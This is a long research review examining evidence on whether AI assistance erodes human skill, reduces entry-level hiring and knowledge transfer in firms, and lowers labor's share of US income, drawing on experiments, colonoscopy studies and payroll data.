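In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a task closer to office work. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. They had to study a short report, diagnose the problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Afterward, everyone had to explain the root cause to the boss without AI and answer two multiple-choice questions.

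Former AI users did no worse than the control group. Among participants who had completed less than half of a postsecondary degree, they did better by 0.171 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Among more educated participants, their advantage was 0.071 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

This result is compatible with the fractions experiments because the follow-up questions were about the same business problem, so a participant could do well by remembering the root cause the AI had given. The gain came from the question about the root cause, with no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Solving a new fraction problem requires a method, so remembering earlier answers does not help. Cruces and colleagues therefore say that some of the gains "carry over" and avoid calling this learning.

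Participants could also earn up to about $18 based on their performance, including on the follow-up questions, so they had a reason to keep trying. The experiment is good evidence that people can use AI and still understand what they have just submitted. That matters for human oversight, since someone who can explain an AI system's diagnosis is better placed to question it. The experiment provides little evidence about whether participants could diagnose the next business problem alone.

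### Skills that people never acquire

Programmers regularly learn new tools at work, and AI may let them finish the job without learning much. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before, though most had coded for at least seven years. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant during the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

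The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17 percent, and Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without in its summary. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill programmers need to catch an AI system's mistakes. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug.

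These programmers had never known the Trio library, so they had not lost a skill. They would need to learn the library to maintain a Trio program without AI. Experience did not appear to protect them. The control group did better on average at every level of coding experience, though the least experienced level had only four people.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In an early pilot, 35 percent of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Participants received a flat fee, so they may have used AI just to finish sooner. The main study relied on screen recordings to prevent this. Cruces and colleagues estimated that 13 percent of their control group had used AI. When people in the control group use AI, the two groups tend to look more alike, which could hide a small benefit or harm.

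An experiment with logic puzzles distinguishes slower learning from loss of skill more clearly, because it measured unaided performance before and after the period when help was available. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to order six objects using five clues. During the middle 20 minutes, some of them could give up a fraction of a point to see where one object belonged. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, not a language model.

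After the help was removed, people who had used it placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask for help, and 33 of the 82 who could ask never did. Those who asked may have found the puzzles harder.

The randomly assigned groups give a fairer comparison. Between the opening and closing tests, people without AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. This order fits the idea that help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test, and accuracy at the end was about the same in all three groups, though people with cheap help were slower. Since every group improved on average, the experiment suggests at most that help slowed learning.

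The only evidence covering several years is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for practicing competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite student contests. The paper's explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who use it to supplement their practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute. That is plausible, but people who are losing interest in programming might also practice less, improve more slowly and rely more on AI.

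### Experienced doctors in Poland

For established professionals, the main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

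The AI analyzed live video and marked possible polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall; it was not a language model. The centers introduced it in late 2021 and switched it on only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each center after the change, while doctors were getting used to the system.

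Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterward. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and thought overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, and it had no comparison group of similar doctors who went without it over the same winter. The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should raise it. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were at least 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detection were 31 percent lower after AI was introduced.

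That adjustment can't rule out every other explanation. The centers did 1,382 eligible colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 before, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in this study. The review lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations.

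The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy barely changed. The doctors may mainly have overlooked less serious growths, although advanced adenomas were rare, so the study could have missed a modest decline. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost the ability to recognize a polyp. Doctors used to the computer's markings might search less actively without them, which would be a problem of attention that a reminder could fix.

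### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the study measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters wide. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

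| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did detectably worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from 24 percent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 percent higher odds, so a modest loss is possible. Individual rates fell for six doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two, which is roughly what chance would produce.

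Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using AI. This would favor reversible diffusion, but the study did not observe anyone losing skill and then regaining it. The researchers averaged results over the whole period after removal, which could have hidden a dip in the first few weeks.

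The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case they had no lost skill to recover. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of 5 millimeters or more, so it could easily have failed to detect the same problem as the Polish study if the Polish doctors were missing mainly small adenomas.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) makes it less likely that continued AI use on other occasions explains the Polish result. The study covered three years at one center in Japan where half of the endoscopy units had AI. Detection without AI did not decline over that time. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, and the rest showed no significant change. However, ordinary improvement with experience could have hidden some loss caused by AI.

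AI may even build skill in beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. The study has 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one unusually careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the difference.

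The Polish study is a serious warning that AI use may erode skill, but it does not establish that this happens to experts in general. It is even weaker evidence about office work, because a colonoscopy system highlights something for the doctor to judge, while a language model can write the whole report.

### Why the results differ

The type of assistance probably explains part of the disagreement. People lose practice when AI gives them the answer instead of directing their attention and leaving the judgment to them. Wu and colleagues cite a chess study in which the effects of assistance depended on whether the AI prescribed moves or told players where to look. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-school students practiced math with a GPT-4 tutor and later did worse without it. A version designed to support learning reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

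Most office workers' tools have no such safeguards. The assistants in these experiments also did less than current coding agents, and participants still had to work out what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which need fewer instructions, but they did not test this.

People's effort while using AI also seems to matter. Among the programmers, the four who had the assistant write all their code scored 39 percent on the quiz, and the seven who asked only about concepts scored 65 percent. Asking about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer. In the Argentine experiment, people who got a lot of help from AI wrote equally good replies to the boss whether they spent a long or a short time on the task. On the later questions without AI, however, those who had spent longer scored 0.732 standard deviations above a reference group of people who had spent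 little time and used little AI, while those who had been quick scored 0.065 above it.

None of the researchers randomly assigned people to make an effort, and conscientious people may do better whatever tool they use. In the second fractions experiment, people who used AI to get answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, those who used it for hints solved 76 percent, and the control group solved 77 percent. People who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent. They had practiced alone, just like the control group, so their higher score probably reflects differences in the people themselves. Self-selection could also explain part of the gap between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers, so the similar scores of the hint and control groups don't establish that hints are harmless.

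Prior expertise has a less consistent effect. Elite programmers on Codeforces seemed to avoid the slower growth associated with AI use, but experienced programmers still learned less about Trio when they had AI. Experts may keep an old skill through years of practice and still fail to learn a new one. If so, senior staff would still be able to check familiar work, but they would understand less and less of their firm's tools and methods as these changed.

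Longer exposure does not clearly produce larger losses across these studies. A few minutes of AI use measurably affected unaided performance on fractions, while three years of use had no visible effect on unaided colonoscopy in Japan. The tasks, tools and people differ too much for this comparison to show that exposure is harmless, but it does show that multiplying the effect of a 15-minute experiment by the number of working days in a year is not a sound way to estimate the annual loss.

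### How quickly skill comes back

If there is a ratchet, going back to unaided work should become harder the longer people have used AI. None of these experiments tests this, because none compares people randomly assigned to short and long periods of use. Comparing doctors in Poland after three months of AI use with doctors in Japan after three years is no substitute, because the two groups differ in country as well as length of use. Neither study measured how long it took anyone to return to their earlier level.

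The lack of evidence on relearning speed matters more, because in Lambiotte's model that speed sets the return threshold, which determines whether people who rely on AI go back to working without it. Liu and colleagues gave people only three problems after removing the AI, which is enough to detect a performance gap but not to measure how fast it closes. They mention an earlier experiment in which undergraduates' lower performance persisted after AI-assisted coursework, but persistence without further practice doesn't show that relearning is slow.

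The Norwegian records could provide a first estimate of recovery time. Researchers could compare each doctor's detection rate across successive sets of 20 colonoscopies after the AI was removed, to see whether it fell and then recovered. A precise answer would require many more doctors. For office work, an employer could randomly assign analysts to one, six or twelve months of AI use, then have them work without it for part of each week until they matched their own earlier results. A comparison group that never used AI would show how much of the improvement came from getting used to the test.

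If AI adoption works as a ratchet, firms should also lose the people, skills and records they need to return to unaided work. The experiments partly support this prediction. Programmers who relied on AI learned less about a new library, and a whole team that worked that way could end up with nobody who understood its own software. The evidence on whether people lose skills they already have is mixed, even in colonoscopy, the most studied case. None of the studies measures whether a firm could hire someone with the missing skill or train its own staff at reasonable cost, which would determine whether individual skill gaps became a lasting problem for the firm.

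The large records of AI use companies now collect won't fill these gaps by themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such records show people using skills they already have but not whether they are forming new ones, while controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across society. An employer could connect the two kinds of evidence by regularly testing staff without AI and comparing the results with how each person had used it. The tests would need to include unfamiliar problems as well as routine ones.

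## Entry-level hiring and the passing on of knowledge within firms

A firm can lose a skill even if none of its employees get worse at their jobs. When experienced people retire or leave, the firm loses whatever they haven't taught to others. Anticipatory disinvestment could make this loss self-reinforcing. If an accounting firm hires fewer juniors because it expects AI to prepare tax returns, it will later have too few people who can prepare a difficult return or notice the AI's mistakes. It then has to rely more on AI, which gives it even less reason to hire juniors.

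Some evidence supports the start of this loop. Employment among young Americans is weakening in the occupations most exposed to AI, apparently because employers are hiring fewer of them, although economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. It is too early to observe the rest of the loop, because someone who missed out on a first job in 2023 would have only about three years of experience today had they been hired.

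### Why an expectation can stop hiring

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, model a firm that hires juniors partly for the seniors they will become. They built the model to study remote work, but it also helps to explain anticipatory disinvestment. The value of a junior to the firm is

$$V_J = \frac{y - w_J + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta_J}.$$

Here $y$ is what the junior adds to yearly output minus the senior time spent on supervision, $w_J$ is the junior's wage, and $V_S$ is the value of a senior. Juniors become seniors at rate $\lambda$ and leave at rate $\delta_J$, and $r$ is the discount rate. The firm hires juniors in proportion to $V_J$.

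As an invented example, suppose the firm loses $10,000 a year on each junior, a senior is worth $150,000 to it, $\lambda$ is 0.2, $\delta_J$ is 0.15 and $r$ is 0.05. A junior is then worth $50,000. If the firm comes to expect that AI will cut the value of a senior to $50,000, a junior is worth nothing and the firm stops hiring juniors, even though AI has not yet taken over any of the work.

But many economists expect AI to make experienced staff more valuable. If $V_S$ rose to $200,000, a junior would be worth $75,000 and the firm should hire more of them. The loop would then need another cause, such as AI doing the routine work that used to cover most of a junior's pay. If that raised the yearly loss on each junior from $10,000 to $40,000, a junior would again be worth nothing to the firm, even though seniors were worth more.

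Firms might also count on hiring seniors whom other firms have trained, but the firms in an industry cannot all do this at once. Lambert and Schindler cite a field experiment in which hiring inexperienced workers revealed their ability to other employers, so the workers benefited more than the firm that took the risk. Employers therefore have a reason to hire too few beginners even without AI.

### Written and tacit knowledge

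New graduates get much of their knowledge from textbooks, manuals and written procedures, but tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentoring and seeing many real cases. An insurer can write down which documents a claim requires, but a claims handler may need years to learn when a complete set of documents looks wrong.

Language models are trained on text, so they should be better substitutes for written knowledge than for tacit knowledge. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson says that the information in AI models overlaps heavily with what inexperienced graduates rely on, while senior workers' knowledge is less affected.

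Beginners usually pick up tacit knowledge while doing simple work that someone else can check. If AI does that work, a firm could lose the way its staff learned to use its manuals, even if it keeps all the manuals themselves.

### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time staff at a time, all at firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and cleaners and construction laborers are in the least exposed.

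Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the study found no widespread job losses across the economy.

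The gap appears to come from hiring. Both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 for workers of all ages. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so layoffs cannot explain the gap. Base pay changed little with exposure, although that measure leaves out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those where they mostly collaborate with it. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the automation measure had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25. The link weakened steadily with age. More collaborative use had no significant link with young people's employment, but was associated with growth about 2 percentage points higher among workers in their forties. This pattern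 is some of the best evidence that AI is affecting employment, because most rival explanations do not predict it.

The evidence on tacit knowledge is weaker. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. With controls for the share of graduates in each occupation, only the result for experienced workers remained.

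### How much of the gap is AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. One reason is that exposed occupations were already on a different path. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the pandemic boom by late 2022, and the remaining 17 came after that.

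Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean that something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that the control removes part of AI's effect, since formal education teaches the kind of knowledge that AI reproduces best.

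The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, which could be due to chance. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The 19 percent figure may therefore be a fair guide to white-collar industries but not to the whole economy. Some jobs may also have moved to startups and other firms outside the ADP sample.

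In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that when they adjust for each firm's overall growth, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. These adjusted estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data processing for the August revision. They acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI has caused.

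Government records support the general direction. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) compared industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it applied to a smaller young workforce, so a normal rate can still mean fewer hires. Employers that hire a quarter of their young workforce each year take on 25 people when that workforce is 100, but only 22 when it is 88.

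*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used national household survey data through September 2026. The number of young people in exposed jobs fell behind by roughly 12 or 13 percent after allowing for changes in less exposed jobs and among older workers, but the number itself hardly changed. The supply of future experts depends more on how many beginners there are than on whether they have kept pace with other groups. The paper also found no proportional fall in young workers' hiring rate compared with older workers, which is hard to reconcile with the ADP result.

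### What happens inside adopting firms

Occupation-level studies cannot identify which employers use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) approximates this by identifying firms that advertised a job dedicated to bringing generative AI into their work. In its data, drawn from LinkedIn résumés and job ads, 10,433 of about 281,000 US firms had done so by March 2025. These firms were mostly large and accounted for about 16 percent of employment in the data.

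From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that later adopted AI and firms that did not. It then fell at the adopting firms, by about 9 percent relative to the others after six quarters. Senior employment showed no similar break. Slower hiring was again the main cause of the fall. Juniors at adopting firms also left less often than before, and slightly more of them were promoted.

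The decline began in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much, so automation alone may not explain it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. In their model, changing the size of a workforce is costly, so a firm avoids hiring someone it expects not to need. This is anticipatory disinvestment, but they say their data cannot test it directly. A better test would compare the timing of each firm's hiring cuts with detailed records of its AI use. Cuts made well before regular use would suggest that managers were acting on expectations.

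Employers' expectations about AI can also be wrong. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey in which 78 percent of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI, but the later studies found that firms hired fewer junior workers, not that more of them left. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that the fall in junior employment could be temporary if firms have overestimated what AI will soon be able to do.

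### Remote work and the hiring slowdown

The best-documented rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They found that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the same jobs that suit remote work (rank correlation 0.77). When they analyzed the two measures separately, a much higher score on either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analyzed them together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

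Their explanation is that juniors working from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly. In the earlier example, halving the rate at which juniors become seniors cuts a junior's value from $50,000 to about $17,000, with no AI involved.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result. When they followed the method as closely as ADP payroll data allowed, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used job seniority, and the payroll and résumé data cover different people. Nobody has yet established which difference explains the conflicting results.

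The timing partly supports the skeptics. The Harvard economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) found that the gap between junior and senior job ads opened in 2021–22, and that its trend did not change when ChatGPT came out. Tucker, by contrast, found a sudden drop in some kinds of hiring at that point, though also signs of earlier shifts. Remote work and AI may also work together, because remote work made many junior tasks self-contained and digital, so a firm could later give them to AI.

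Interest rates are a weaker explanation. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* and other critiques of the Stanford study cite them because US rates began rising in March 2022. But controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the ADP estimate almost unchanged, and Tucker's analysis attributes at most a quarter of young workers' relative decline to interest-rate shocks.

EPI's *Class of 2026* attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to a low overall hiring rate. A hiring freeze hurts people looking for a first job much more than people who already have one, and employers fill many exposed jobs with new college graduates. This probably explains part of the decline, but the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree.

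If remote work or a weak job market caused most of the fall in entry-level hiring, the fall would be poor evidence for anticipatory disinvestment. But it would still lead to the same shortage of experienced people ten years later, and the same temptation to fill the gap with AI.

### South Korea and Europe

South Korea lost 285,000 youth jobs in four years, 268,000 of them in industries with high AI exposure, according to a Bank of Korea report covered in Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026). Youth employment fell by 31.4 percent in information services and 16.6 percent in computer programming, while employment of people in their fifties grew in the same industries. The shrinking number of young Koreans would reduce youth employment even without AI, but it doesn't by itself explain why the losses were so concentrated in high-exposure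 industries.

As in the US, the losses were worse where firms used AI to replace human tasks than where they used it to assist people. Unlike in the US, more young people also left or lost jobs they already had (Hong 2026, *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소*). Some of them became unemployed, so not all of them had moved to better jobs.

Even so, the head of the bank's employment research team said it was hard to call AI the main cause. He said it speeds up existing changes, including a preference for experienced recruits and the end of pandemic over-hiring. In October, the bank also blamed inflexible employment rules and a semiconductor-driven economy that creates relatively few regular jobs, according to *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* (Jun, 2026).

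European studies have found different effects. Lambert and Schindler cite a British study that found job cuts concentrated among juniors at highly exposed firms, and a Danish one that found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The Danish researchers measured whether people actually used AI, so their results are less easily confused with the effects of remote work, but two years is a short time for firms to reorganize.

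### Are firms losing knowledge?

When a firm hires fewer junior staff, fewer people are available to learn what its experienced staff know. This does not show that the firm has already lost any of that knowledge, and there is little direct evidence of such a loss.

The closest evidence concerns the work that beginners do. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched job ads to standard lists of tasks and found that, after 2023, firms adopting AI increasingly dropped AI-exposed tasks from junior jobs without adding senior tasks in their place. The juniors these firms still hire may therefore get less practice on simple work without getting earlier practice on difficult work. However, job ads may leave out tasks that juniors still do.

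Research shows that teaching at work can easily suffer, but most of it studies physical distance between colleagues rather than AI. In one study that Lambert and Schindler cite, sitting near colleagues increased the feedback that software engineers received by 18.3 percent, and the youngest benefited most. Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI* describes a firm that was willing to teach juniors who could work near colleagues but otherwise avoided inexperienced recruits. AI could also reduce teaching if juniors ask a chatbot the questions they used to ask a colleague, but it could instead give experienced staff more time to teach.

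Code review is one of the main ways senior programmers teach. At the company He and colleagues studied, human reviewers commented on a smaller share of code changes than before, but the volume of changes grew so much that the number with comments rose by about two-thirds. Programmers may be getting as much feedback as before on a smaller share of their work.

Whether teams understand code they did not write is even less clear. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had used AI knew less about an unfamiliar library than those who had not, and Quispe and Xu found that programmers started using new languages with the help of an agent. Neither study tested whole teams. An employer could test them by comparing how long they take, without AI, to repair a fault in AI-written code and one in similar code written by colleagues.

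None of the hiring studies measures training budgets, apprenticeships or documentation. Training spending per recruit would be a better measure than total training budgets, because a firm that hires fewer beginners will spend less on training them even if it trains each one as well as before. Documentation could improve while tacit knowledge disappears, since AI can draft manuals quickly but can't record a judgment that nobody has put into words. The Bank of Korea said that firms have less incentive to train newcomers when they prefer experienced recruits, which is a plausible interpretation of their hiring but doesn't show what they spend on training.

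The remaining evidence comes from surveys and anecdotes. In a US employer survey described in NTD's *Hiring Outlook for College Graduates Worst in 5 Years, US Employers Say*, 61 percent said they were not replacing junior roles with AI, 25 percent were unsure and 14 percent were discussing it. Hosseini and Lichtinger quote a press remark by an executive at a recruiting firm, who said marketing agencies had nearly stopped asking for entry-level staff. Neither source shows how many experienced people these firms will have in ten years.

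### IBM's graduate hiring

Some employers are instead increasing entry-level hiring. In February 2026, IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the US. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes her as saying that this included "all these jobs that we're being told AI can do." IBM has automated a lot of its own office work. Its internal AI agent answers 94 percent of employees' human resources questions without passing them to a person.

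The announcement suggests that a firm can use AI heavily and still hire beginners. It is weaker evidence that hiring is recovering, because a plan may not turn into jobs, and tripling could mean a few hundred people or many thousands, depending on the starting point. Data on how many of these recruits are still at IBM in 2030, and what work they have learned to do, would be much more useful.

Ford instead returned to veteran engineers, which works only while veterans are available. When a firm trains beginners, it and its rivals later have more experienced people to hire.

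### From fewer beginners to fewer experts

A drop in entry-level hiring becomes hard to reverse only if it lasts long enough to reduce the number of experienced workers. Suppose an occupation exposed to AI normally takes in 100 beginners a year, but from year 1 takes in only 81. Also assume that everyone stays for a full career, that nobody joins later from another occupation, and that "mid-career" means 5 to 14 years of experience.

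At the end of year 10, the mid-career group consists of ten yearly intakes. The five hired before the cut have 100 people each, and the other five have 81 each. The total is 905 instead of 1,000, so the group is 9.5 percent smaller.

| Years since the cut began | Mid-career shortfall if the cut is permanent | Mid-career shortfall if the cut lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 5.7% |
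| 15 | 19% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 19% | 0% |

The long delay makes the problem easy to ignore. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, people aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. The 11 percent fall in employment among these exposed young workers reduced the whole workforce by only about half a percent.

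The calculation probably overstates the shortage in one respect, because the 19 percent is a shortfall in young people's employment relative to less exposed occupations, not a direct measure of yearly intake. If the occupation would not have grown anyway, the 11 percent fall is a better guide, and the mid-career group would be 5.5 percent smaller after ten years. If the number of young people in exposed jobs has hardly changed, as the household survey indicates, there may be almost no shortage.

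Firms can also reduce the shortfall by keeping people longer. If 5 percent of the workforce normally leaves the occupation each year, the shortfall after ten years is slightly larger, at 10.7 percent, because recent intakes make up more of the group. Lowering the leaving rate to about 3.7 percent from the start would eliminate the shortfall. Departures have slowed since 2022, though they may speed up again when the job market improves.

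Headcounts could also understate the loss. If the 81 beginners learned a quarter less because AI did their practice work, each of the smaller intakes would bring only about 61 people's worth of experience. After ten years, the mid-career group's combined experience would be nearly 20 percent lower, about twice the loss in headcount. The one-quarter figure is invented, but the example shows why employers need to know what their juniors are learning as well as how many they have.

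A shortage of experienced workers would reinforce itself if it made firms even less willing to train beginners. In Lambert and Schindler's model, a shortage has two opposing effects. It makes senior workers' time more expensive, which raises the cost of supervising a junior, but it also makes a future senior worth more, so the junior is a better investment. Firms that look ten years ahead and expect to keep the people they train would hire more beginners. Firms that consider only this year's supervision costs, or expect AI to replace the seniors too, would hire fewer, leaving fewer people to train later recruits.

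## Total employment and labor's share of income

American workers are receiving the smallest share of income on record. Most of the decline happened before anyone used language models at work, and studies of whole economies have found little sign that AI has reduced total employment or average pay. The falling share is therefore weak evidence for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, although it matches one of the hypothesis's predictions.

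### Why income stands in for influence

Labor share is the part of national income paid to workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats it as a rough measure of human influence because most people get their spending power from work. In the paper's example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they do useful work. If AI did that work, less money would go to workers and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes would also lose their force. In the relative form of disempowerment, labor's share gradually falls toward zero while the economy grows.

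Kulveit and colleagues put the US labor share at around 60 percent and describe it as stable for over a century. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026. The two figures measure different things, so the gap of roughly ten points doesn't show that labor's share fell by that much.

### Who counts as labor

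The 49.6 percent is employees' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from production in the country. That total also includes profits, rent, interest, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed, so none of a self-employed plumber's income is counted as labor's share.

The 60 percent figure comes from the Penn World Table, an international database whose labor share includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes a similar adjustment to the official US labor share, assuming that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

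| Measure | Self-employed people's work | Coverage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income | Not counted as labor | Whole economy | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics labor share | Counted at employees' hourly pay | Nonfarm businesses, about 76% of GDP | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Penn World Table, as cited by Kulveit and colleagues | Counted, using an estimate | Whole economy | About 60% |

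Suppose a country earns $100. Employees get $50, the self-employed get $10, and the other $40 is profit, rent and so on. Of the $10, $7 is for the work of the self-employed and $3 is a return on their tools and premises. Labor's share is 50 percent if it counts only employees' pay and 57 percent if it also counts the $7. If half of the self-employed became employees on the same pay, the first measure would rise to 53.5 percent, although nobody's work or income had changed. Any comparison over time therefore has to use a single measure.

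### Before and after 2022

The Bureau of Labor Statistics labor share series is the best one to use here because it goes back to 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts it up to early 2026, and Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives the figure for 2000. The latest figures come from the bureau's releases, including one for late 2025 and a revised one from December 2026.

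| Period | Labor share, nonfarm businesses |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since 2010 | Mostly 54–57% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

Labor's share of income has fallen about 11 percentage points since 2000, and 7 to 10 points of that decline had occurred by the 2010s. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the decline to 2001. So the share has not stayed stable over the past century, at least on this measure, and language models cannot explain most of the fall.

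They could still explain the latest part of it. The labor share is total pay divided by the value of output, so its growth rate is approximately

$$g_{\text{share}} \approx g_{\text{hourly pay}} - g_{\text{output per hour}} - g_{\text{output prices}}.$$

The bureau's September release has all three components for the business sector, which is almost the same as nonfarm business.

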